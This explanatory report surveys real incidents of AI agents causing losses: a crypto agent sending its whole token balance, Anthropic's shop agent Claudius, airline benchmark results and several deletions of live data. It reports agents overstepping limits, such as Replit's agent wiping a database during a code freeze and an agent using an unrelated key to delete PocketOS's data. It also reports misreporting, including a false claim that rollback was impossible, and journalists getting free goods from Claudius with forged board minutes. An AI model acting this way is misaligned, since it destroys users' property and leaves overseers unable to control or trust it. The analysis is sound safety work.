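An agent may have permission to pay and choose a recipient its principal would accept, but still send the wrong amount. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes how this happened in February 2026. As an experiment, Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency, and told it to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the instruction was instead to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes.

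Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent 5% of the tokens to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged for money on X. Pash found this amusing and let it continue.

The trouble began when the agent produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request in that session, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's saved notes survived, but none mentioned the 5% holding, which it had only come across during the lost session. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these, the agent picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that it already owned millions of them.

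Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its tokens, then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. At the market price SolanaFloor gives, it sent more than a thousand times as many tokens as it had just bought. Checking the balance before the purchase too would have shown how many tokens were new.

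The agent made an ordinary tool call with a wrong argument. The wallet showed the correct balance, but the agent misunderstood the number. Unlike Operator, which had no authority to spend anything, this agent had implied authority to give gifts, because Pash had accepted several and told it to carry on. That authority would have covered another $300 gift, but even a very loose reading of "have fun" does not cover accidentally giving away every token in the wallet.

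Pash at first suspected an attack but found no sign of one. The user's story about the uncle was probably false and may well have persuaded the agent to send a gift, but the user asked for 4 SOL, and the story did not cause the agent to misread its balance. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions the transfer alongside a case in which an attacker's injected command made an agent called AIxbt send away $100,000 in cryptocurrency. That payment does not count as an erroneous tool call because the attacker caused it. The paper also explains that mistaken transfers are hard to recover because no bank or other central authority can reverse a blockchain transaction.

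It is much less clear how much the mistake cost. Even the intended gift varies, from "four dollars" in the agent's own post, which ForkLog quotes, to $100 in Marino and Juels's paper and about $300 in Pash's account. The published values of the tokens it actually sent differ even more:

| Value | Source | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $450,000 | Pash | Pash's estimate of the tokens' worth |
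| About $441,000 | SolanaFloor | Market value at the time of the transfer |
| "A quarter million dollars" | The agent's post, quoted by ForkLog | Not explained |
| About $40,000 | SolanaFloor | What the recipient reportedly got by selling within about 15 minutes |
| Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor | Market value after the price rose |

The larger figures multiply the number of tokens by the market price, but nobody could have sold 5% of the supply at that price, because a large sale drives the price down, especially when there are few buyers. The $40,000 is the best evidence of what the tokens were worth in cash that day, although a more patient seller might have got more. Pash had paid nothing for nearly all of the tokens.

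Some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt. The blockchain's public records show that the transfer and the sale took place, but the explanation for them comes from Pash. The publicity was profitable, because the agent's wallet earned a fee whenever someone traded the token. Pash writes that by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times the original stake.

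## Prices, discounts and refunds that break the seller's rules

An agent that works for a shop or an airline can lose the business money by charging too little or refunding too much. Companies set rules to prevent this, such as minimum prices, conditions for discounts and limits on refunds. A policy violation is a transaction that the company's software accepts but its rules forbid.

Agents can break the seller's rules because the software often enforces only some of them and leaves the agent to follow the rest. If the compensation rate of $50 per passenger for a delay appears only in the agent's written instructions, the payment system won't stop the agent from paying $100 instead.

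Prices, discounts and refunds that break the seller's rules are hard to catch, because the customer is satisfied and the payment system records a success. An undeserved discount looks like an ordinary sale at a lower price. To find it, the company has to compare the sale with its rules and the facts about the customer. Checking every sale this way would use up much of the labour the agent saves.

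### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack. Andon Labs's staff did the physical work and played the wholesaler.

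Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published sets no minimum price and doesn't mention discounts. Most of the bad deals therefore broke no specific rule, but they were still errors because they defeated the shop's purpose.

An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius started a line of "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without doing any research, and some were below cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell at a loss.

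Customers also talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they made up "99%" of its customers. A discount for nearly everyone is a price cut, and it can easily wipe out the profit. Suppose an item costs the shop $3 and sells for $4:

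```
margin = (price - cost) / price = (4 - 3) / 4 = 25%
```

With 25% off, the customer pays $3 and the shop earns nothing. The shop loses money on any item with a smaller margin. Claudius replied that the employee had made "an excellent point" and later announced it would abolish the discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius also made mistakes that lost the shop potential income. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. This was a false statement rather than an erroneous tool call, but the shop could have lost every payment sent there.

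The shop lost money overall. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It expected that better tools and instructions would prevent many of the errors.

### A second version with a manager

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), describes the results of these improvements. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item in stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The business started to make money, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items, and it sold hats with its own brand name very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not establish.

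Claudius also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which introduced the rule "No pricing under 50% margin," meaning that the price has to be at least twice the cost. A sale can break this rule and still be profitable. If an item costs $2 and sells for $4, a 25% discount lowers the price to $3, which leaves a $1 profit but only a 33% margin.

Cash was supposed to approve all financial decisions. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunding a $4 item costs the shop as much as giving four customers a 25% discount on it. Anthropic reports these changes only as proportions, so it is unclear whether the concessions cost less in total. Anthropic suspects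 that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, which used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. This is plausible, because an agent that looks up an item's cost before quoting a price is less likely to sell below cost. But Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so it is impossible to tell from the better results how much each factor contributed.

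One proposed deal would have broken the law. An engineer asked to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen by January or collect it from the engineer if the price had fallen. At 80 cents a pound, the highest price Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent objected, but another employee knew that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash then cancelled the plan.

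### The newsroom machine

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try the shop for the first time. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks the newspaper's journalists spent with it. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch-screen kiosk, and customers paid on the honor system. Claudius started with $1,000. Joanna Stern, who wrote the article, stocked the machine.

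The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, at first refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and rejected requests for cigarettes. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 colleagues. One of them, Katherine Long, tried over more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", when everything would be free.

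Another journalist, Rob Barry, extended the promotion by telling Claudius that it was violating a company rule, which he had invented, and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

By then the machine was more than $1,000 in the red, according to the article, though the headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars". The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. In this version a person had to approve each purchase, so somebody at the newspaper presumably approved the PlayStation. Claudius could set prices without approval, and the kiosk accepted a price of zero.

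After a week, Anthropic installed a second version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a manager, Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts. Long then posted forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Cash at first demanded that a named board member confirm them. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision anyway, and everything became free again.

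This failure is more worrying than the first because the agents had already identified the fraud and chosen a sensible way to check it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the conversation had become too long for the model to keep track of its goals and limits. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

### Errors and persuasion

The newsroom's losses are poor evidence of how often agents make pricing errors. Barry invented a rule and Long forged minutes to get free goods, so for this report's purposes they were attackers, even though Anthropic had invited them to test the machine. The resulting zero prices were not erroneous tool calls. The case still shows that a seller's agent can be easy to deceive, and that one successful lie can affect every price in the shop.

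The events in Anthropic's own office are harder to classify. Asking for a discount is ordinary haggling, and a seller is free to refuse. An agent that gives discounts to whoever asks is making a mistake, even if the customers are asking to amuse themselves. Quoting prices without checking its costs was also Claudius's own mistake.

In its first post, Anthropic attributes the losses on tungsten cubes to prices that Claudius offered without research. In its second, Anthropic says that "mischievous" employees goaded Claudius into selling at a loss. Both may be true. The customers pushed for low prices, but they did not conceal what the cubes had cost, and Claudius could have compared the price with the cost before agreeing. The loss on the cubes, the largest in the first phase, therefore counts at least partly as an error. The cheap hats may be a clearer example of error, since nobody is known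 to have asked for a lower price.

### The AI-run businesses of 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents whole businesses to run, and these businesses have lost more money for different reasons. In San Francisco, a Claude-based agent called Luna got $100,000 to open and manage a shop. About five months after the shop was first reported, Luna had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI.

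Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites Associated Press figures showing that Mona, the agent at a Stockholm café, started with about $21,000 in April. Within roughly a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for any dish on the menu. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, but also reports that Andon Labs attributes much of it to setup costs, which seems a more plausible explanation for most of the spending.

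These accounts describe slow trade and over-ordering rather than giveaways. The newer agents may be better at holding a price, but it may also be that ordinary customers don't spend hours trying to trick a shop. Luna had few customers of any kind. The size of the losses is a poor measure of which agent was better at its job, because a shop with rent and wages to pay has much higher costs than a fridge in an office.

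The agents' memory remained a problem. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that once an old order no longer fits into the text the model can take in, Mona forgets having placed it. Agents can also forget rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot a staff policy it had written, and needed a reminder before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, described a related weakness to Fortune (2026), saying that the company's vending agent is "really good" at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

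### How the airline test works

An airline has many more rules than a vending machine, covering fares, bags, cancellations and compensation. Air Canada's chatbot described a discount but did not grant one. Researchers use simulations to study agents that can grant refunds and change fares under written rules. Nobody gains or loses real money in these simulations.

The most widely used test is TAU-bench, the forerunner of the test by Barres and colleagues. In each airline task, the agent receives the airline's rules, along with tools for reading and changing a database of customers, flights and bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that sets out what the customer wants and how to react to a refusal. When the conversation ends, the test compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks whether the agent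 told the customer certain facts. The agent scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave three models four attempts at each task. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its attempts at the airline tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking in 48% and Mistral-Large-3 in 40%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

GPT-5 solved 44% of the tasks on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, its 60% success rate per attempt would have produced a figure of only about 13% (0.6⁴), so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. An airline's agent might similarly handle most requests correctly but repeatedly mishandle the same kind of refund. Some of the difficult tasks may be flawed, because Cao and colleagues found a few whose answer key would penalise an action that the airline's rules allow.

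### Wrong refunds, charges and bags

An agent that gives up and one that charges the wrong card both score 0, so an airline can't tell from the score what a failure would have cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, therefore examined the records of what agents did, as part of a project that ran 21,730 attempts at nine tests. A language model searched the records for specified kinds of behaviour, such as a call to the right tool with a wrong value. The researchers checked 36 of the airline runs it had flagged and agreed with 94% of the flags.

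In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded a customer $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. The $200 would be consistent with paying two passengers at the rate for a cancelled flight. In another run, GPT-5 should have charged $50 for an extra bag, but its final call entered the number of paid bags as zero. The airline would have lost $100 in the first case and $50 in the second. The software accepted both calls even though they broke the airline's rules.

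In the most expensive of these errors, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method of a customer whose budget was $1,000. A real customer would probably have noticed this quickly. In other runs, the same model used the wrong credit card for a purchase it could not reverse, and put a customer's return flights in business class after the customer asked to keep them in economy.

These examples cannot show how often such errors happen. They come from a version of the agent whose instructions included sample conversations. Kapoor and colleagues found that some of these conversations came from the test itself, so they removed this agent from their scores because it had in effect seen some of the answers. The leak should have made the tasks easier, so it probably doesn't explain the wrong refund or the free bag, but it makes the agent's overall results unusable.

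### $69 agreed, $209 charged

Even a score of 1 can hide a broken rule. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for an attempt that reaches the right result by improper means. They had GPT-5 read each conversation and make six checks. Four concerned the airline's rules and records: whether the agent's actions followed the rules, whether it described the rules correctly, whether it had done what it said it had done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two were whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's questions. An attempt counted only if it passed the original test and all six checks:

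```
U' = U × I1 × I2 × I3 × I4 × I5 × I6
```

U is the original score, and each I is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, so a single failure reduces the result to 0. The study also covered TAU-bench's simulated shop:

| Model | Test | Original success rate | Success rate after the checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
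| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed, which matters especially when it judged its own conversations.

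In one of the confirmed cases, a customer wanted to upgrade a basic economy ticket from Newark to Chicago. The agent, running on Mistral-Large-3, said the old ticket had cost $131 and the new one would cost an estimated $200, a difference of $69. It had not looked up the new fare. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card. The agent then called the booking-change tool. The new fare was $340, so the software took $209 from the card.

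The attempt scored 1 because the upgrade and the gift card used to pay for it matched the test's expected result. The airline received the correct fare, but the agent broke a different rule, which requires the customer to confirm the details before a payment. The agent had asked the customer to confirm a price it had guessed, so the customer had not consented to the other $140.

The agent seems not to have invented the $131 price it gave for the old ticket. The software charged $209, which is $340 minus $131, so it too seems to have treated $131 as the old fare. Cao and colleagues call the case a bait-and-switch that began with an invented low price, because the booking record showed a payment of $161, but the other $30 may have been for an extra. They also write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, but the agent's next message gave the $209 charge and the remaining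 balance of $71. The simulated customer went on to ask about bags, though a real one might well have objected on learning of the charge.

Kimi-K2-Thinking made a similar mistake about consent in two other cases. It offered to refund the price difference to a travel certificate, which the software does not allow. When the software rejected the call, the agent sent the money, $2,580 in one case and $414 in the other, to a gift card without asking again. Both customers got their money, and the agent told at least one of them in its final message where it had gone, so the harm would have been small.

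The rates of 27% to 78% include many violations that were false statements, such as a wrong baggage allowance, so they don't measure how often transactions break an airline's rules. A forbidden refund would normally change the database and make the attempt fail, so it would be left out of the rates, which cover only successful attempts. An attempt can also fail without a forbidden transaction. In one task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and then prepared a new booking for $186, which the rules allowed. The answer key would have marked the new booking as a failure, but the conversation ended before the agent could make it. To count forbidden refunds and discounts, someone would have to compare every change to the database with the rules.

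Sending difficult requests to a person would not prevent every violation either. In another task, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership. It then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the customer a "Gold member" and asked for an exception. The test counted the attempt as a success because the database had not changed. At a real airline, an employee who trusted the summary could have approved compensation the customer was not owed.

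## Deleted data and the question of whether an action can be undone

When an agent deletes data, the company can restore it only if a copy exists somewhere, whereas an excessive refund loses the company a known sum that the customer could in principle pay back.

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects in time, with little effort and expense compared with the harm. Reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on whether what is needed to undo the action still exists, how long recovery takes, and who suffers in the meantime.

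*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 695 incidents involving chatbots and agents. In 42 of them, the people affected had no effective way to repair the harm. Systems with little autonomy usually caused this harm by writing something, such as a false claim about a person, while more autonomous systems caused it by taking an action, which often destroyed what was needed to repair the harm. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waitlist and then reported that it could not restore the stranger's place. Even a temporary loss can affect outsiders, as when Amazon's Kiro agent cut off a cloud service for about 13 hours.

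### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code, which meant changing nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then ran commands that wiped the live database. Dhaka Stream reported the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

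The freeze seems to have been only an instruction that nothing in Replit's software enforced. Lemkin had some warning of this, as he wrote in his post about the deletion (reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*) that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is not a barrier, because an agent weighs it against its other instructions.

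Lemkin had ruled out any change, so the deletion was forbidden, whatever caused it. The last chance to stop it came after the agent wrote the command and before Replit's software ran it.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. But a full rollback discards all work done since the saved state, and Lemkin had spent that day rewriting the app's main pages.

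The deletion was therefore largely reversible. A copy existed, Lemkin had the data back within about a week, and the inconvenience seems to have fallen mainly on him. The agent's false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. At least one public record still has the outcome wrong. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss".

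Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an unfinished app would not touch real data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, which would give users the freeze Lemkin thought he had by letting them discuss a project with the agent without letting the agent change it.

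### Antigravity and the Recycle Bin

Google's Antigravity is a program for writing software with an AI agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* concerns a user known as Tassos M., who was building an app for sorting photos in November 2025. The app needed a restart, so Tassos asked the agent to clear its cache, which holds temporary files that a program can recreate. The agent reportedly ran this command:

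```
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

The command `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `d:\` is the top level of the D drive. According to Agentpedia, `/q` suppresses the "Are you sure?" prompt that Windows would otherwise show. The same command would have done what Tassos wanted if the agent had given it the cache folder's path instead of `d:\`.

The last chance to stop the deletion was just before the command ran, but Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking for approval. The `/q` option also turned off Windows' confirmation prompt, though an agent could presumably have answered that prompt itself. In a Reddit post quoted by Slashdot, Tassos accepted some of the blame but argued that responsibility is shared if a tool can issue a catastrophic, irreversible command.

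A file deleted from the Windows desktop normally goes to the Recycle Bin, where the user can retrieve it, but `rmdir` skips the bin. It removes the drive's record of where each file is, but the contents usually stay in place until something overwrites them. Recovery software may still find them, though the chance shrinks the longer the drive stays in use. Tassos tried a recovery program, but it would not restore any images, videos or other media, according to Fudzilla. With solid-state drives, the computer often also sends a signal called TRIM, which tells the drive that it may clear the deleted data. Docker, a software company, mentions TRIM in its account of a similar case, where Claude ran a cleanup command that named three project folders and the user's entire home folder.

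The evidence comes from Tassos, who published the chat text and an 11-minute video, according to Windows Central. Google said it was aware of the report and investigating, which neither confirms nor contradicts it. In July 2026, another user reported on Google's developer forum, under the heading *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped a C drive, but this is also one person's account.

### Live data mistaken for a copy

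In two cases from 2026, an agent intended to work on something disposable but destroyed the original. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied the live database.

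Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and fill it again. The error was a wrong argument, which probably followed from a false belief about the database. It had to be caught before Prisma started, but a person asked to approve the command might have let it through because its name, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests a harmless comparison.

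The larger loss came in September. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a developer had asked Anthropic's Claude Code to make a series of repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of them, and the remaining jobs included updating a mirror, a second copy of the project used for testing.

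Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted what it found there.

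The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project, which would mean about 87% of the deleted files were the wrong ones.

The agent wrongly assumed that everything inside the mirror was a copy. The last practical moment to stop it was before the script started, because after that a person would have had less than two minutes to notice the problem and intervene. A trial run that only listed the files might not have looked alarming, because files reached through a junction can appear under the mirror's own path. The total, more than seven times the size of the mirror, would have been a better clue. The agent told the developer to stop and read its message only after the script had finished.

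Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can access, but on Windows the built-in version works only if the user installs a Linux layer called WSL2. The sandbox would have helped only if it had blocked access to the live files.

The developer used Git, which lets people restore earlier versions of a project. Git stores those versions in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. Developers usually keep another copy on a remote service such as GitHub, but this developer admitted having no current one. This account rests on the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post, which the developer or Reddit has since removed, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The explanation is technically plausible and the numbers are consistent, but nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

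### The lost television season

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the fully edited second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on November 22. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the report the same morning, and its headline presented the agent's role as fact. But the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

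TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed the "human factor" and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had "acted independently". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reasonably objected that this did not rule out AI, since a person could have made the mistake while using an agent. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

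TV4 commissioned the programme but did not run the server, and Priestley gives no technical details of the investigation. Still, a named official and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources. On present evidence, the case should not be classed as an erroneous tool call, though many people will remember it as one. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation below the headline, then tells the story as though an agent were responsible.

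Nobody disputes that the edited episodes are gone. TV4 has postponed the series to 2027, leaving a gap in its schedule. Mastiff still has the raw footage, so its editors can make the episodes again, but Örn puts the lost work at many hundreds of days. Repeating that work is closer to replacing the season than to undoing the deletion.

With a working backup, the deletion would have caused only a short interruption, whether a person or an agent was responsible. Testing the backup beforehand could have revealed that it did not work, in time to prevent the delay. A backup must also be stored where the agent cannot delete it. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds.

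### What an agent's confession is worth

In all four cases that involved an agent, the agent admitted fault afterwards. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. The model generates these messages in the same way as any other text, from the conversation so far, which includes the user's instructions, the command, the result and often an angry question. It has no record of the computations that led it to choose the command. An apology with an explanation is a likely reply to an accusation, whether or not the explanation is correct.

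The user's question can also affect the agent's answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent made its admission "when pushed". Tassos asked Antigravity's agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything on the drive, and it replied that he "absolutely did not". This was true, but the agent didn't mention that Turbo mode had let it run the command without his approval.

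Some of these explanations are wrong on points that anyone can check. Antigravity's agent wrote that the command had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of `/q`, but `rmdir` does that with or without `/q`. The agent also wrote that the system had "critically mishandled" the command, but if the command was the one Tassos reported, Windows did what it specified. A mishandled command would be a fault in other software and would need a different remedy from a wrong path, which is the agent's error.

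Other agents have given equally doubtful accounts. In a forum post by Saw_Moe in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, the agent admits it accidentally ran a command that deleted a whole directory, and then writes that the command "went rogue". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent explained its mistake as "Sorry, typo", although it had apparently mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup, which is a different error from mistyping a path.

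An agent's admission that it deleted data can still be useful. In the July database case, the agent wrote that it had destroyed the live database, and the reported command supports this because it contains the live database's address instead of the scratch copy's. A prompt admission also lets the user stop using a drive before new data overwrites the lost files. But the command, the logs and the surviving data are much better evidence of what happened than the agent's account.

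No comparable evidence supports claims about an agent's motive, such as the "panic" of Replit's agent, or accusations that an agent meant to deceive. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that Replit's agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. Even if the data was false, that would not establish that the agent produced it to hide something.

### Undoing a payment

Money is easier to replace than data because any dollar can replace another, while a deleted photograph can only be restored from a copy. Shops, banks and card companies can often reverse a payment. A customer whose agent bought the wrong stapler can usually return it and get a refund in a few days, perhaps losing the delivery charge. Food is harder to return, but a shop can refund a box of eggs without asking for them back.

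A cryptocurrency transfer, like the one Lobstar Wilde made by mistake, usually can't be reversed, so the sender has to persuade the recipient to return the money. The blockchain keeps a complete record of the transfer, but that record can't restore the money the way a backup can restore deleted data.

A company can make deletions reversible by keeping a tested backup where the agent cannot reach it. Backing up a cryptocurrency wallet does not protect its balance in this way, because restoring the wallet does not bring back coins that have left it. The company has to limit possible losses before a transfer happens, for example by keeping little money in the wallet or requiring a person to approve large payments.

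## Permissions, approvals and attempts to stop an agent

Instructions, permissions, confirmation steps and stop commands can all restrain an agent, but they differ in what enforces them.

An instruction such as "don't delete anything" is only text in the model's prompt, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some of which described a flaw that had not yet done harm. Instructions that the agent didn't follow contributed to the problem in 56 of the reports. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction while condensing a long session.

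When an agent sends a request to a database or mail service, it includes an access key, and the service rejects any action the key doesn't permit. An agent's permission scope is everything its keys and logins technically let it do, regardless of its instructions. People often leave the scope wide and rely on an instruction to limit what the agent does, as Lemkin did with the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored.

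A confirmation step is meant to make the agent wait for a person's approval. The agent can't skip the step if software blocks the tool call until the person answers, although the person may still carelessly approve an erroneous call. A step that relies on the model to ask is just another instruction the model can fail to follow, which is how Operator could buy eggs without Fowler's approval.

Typing "stop" into the chat gives the model another instruction, which it may not follow. Shutting down the program that carries out the agent's tool calls prevents further calls regardless of what the model would have written next, but it doesn't cancel requests the program has already sent.

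### PocketOS and the key for web domains

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding agent in Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

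The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the system used for testing. It found that login credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway's servers. It needed an access key to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the key could also delete data.

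The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume that held the live database. Railway's software accepted the key and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and Crane's newest usable copy was three months old.

The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

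Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* report a 30-hour outage. This may be a misreading of Crane's post, which says Railway had gone 30 hours without saying whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS's customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The OECD files the incident under April 27, but Crane places it on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of April 23, which makes it April 24.

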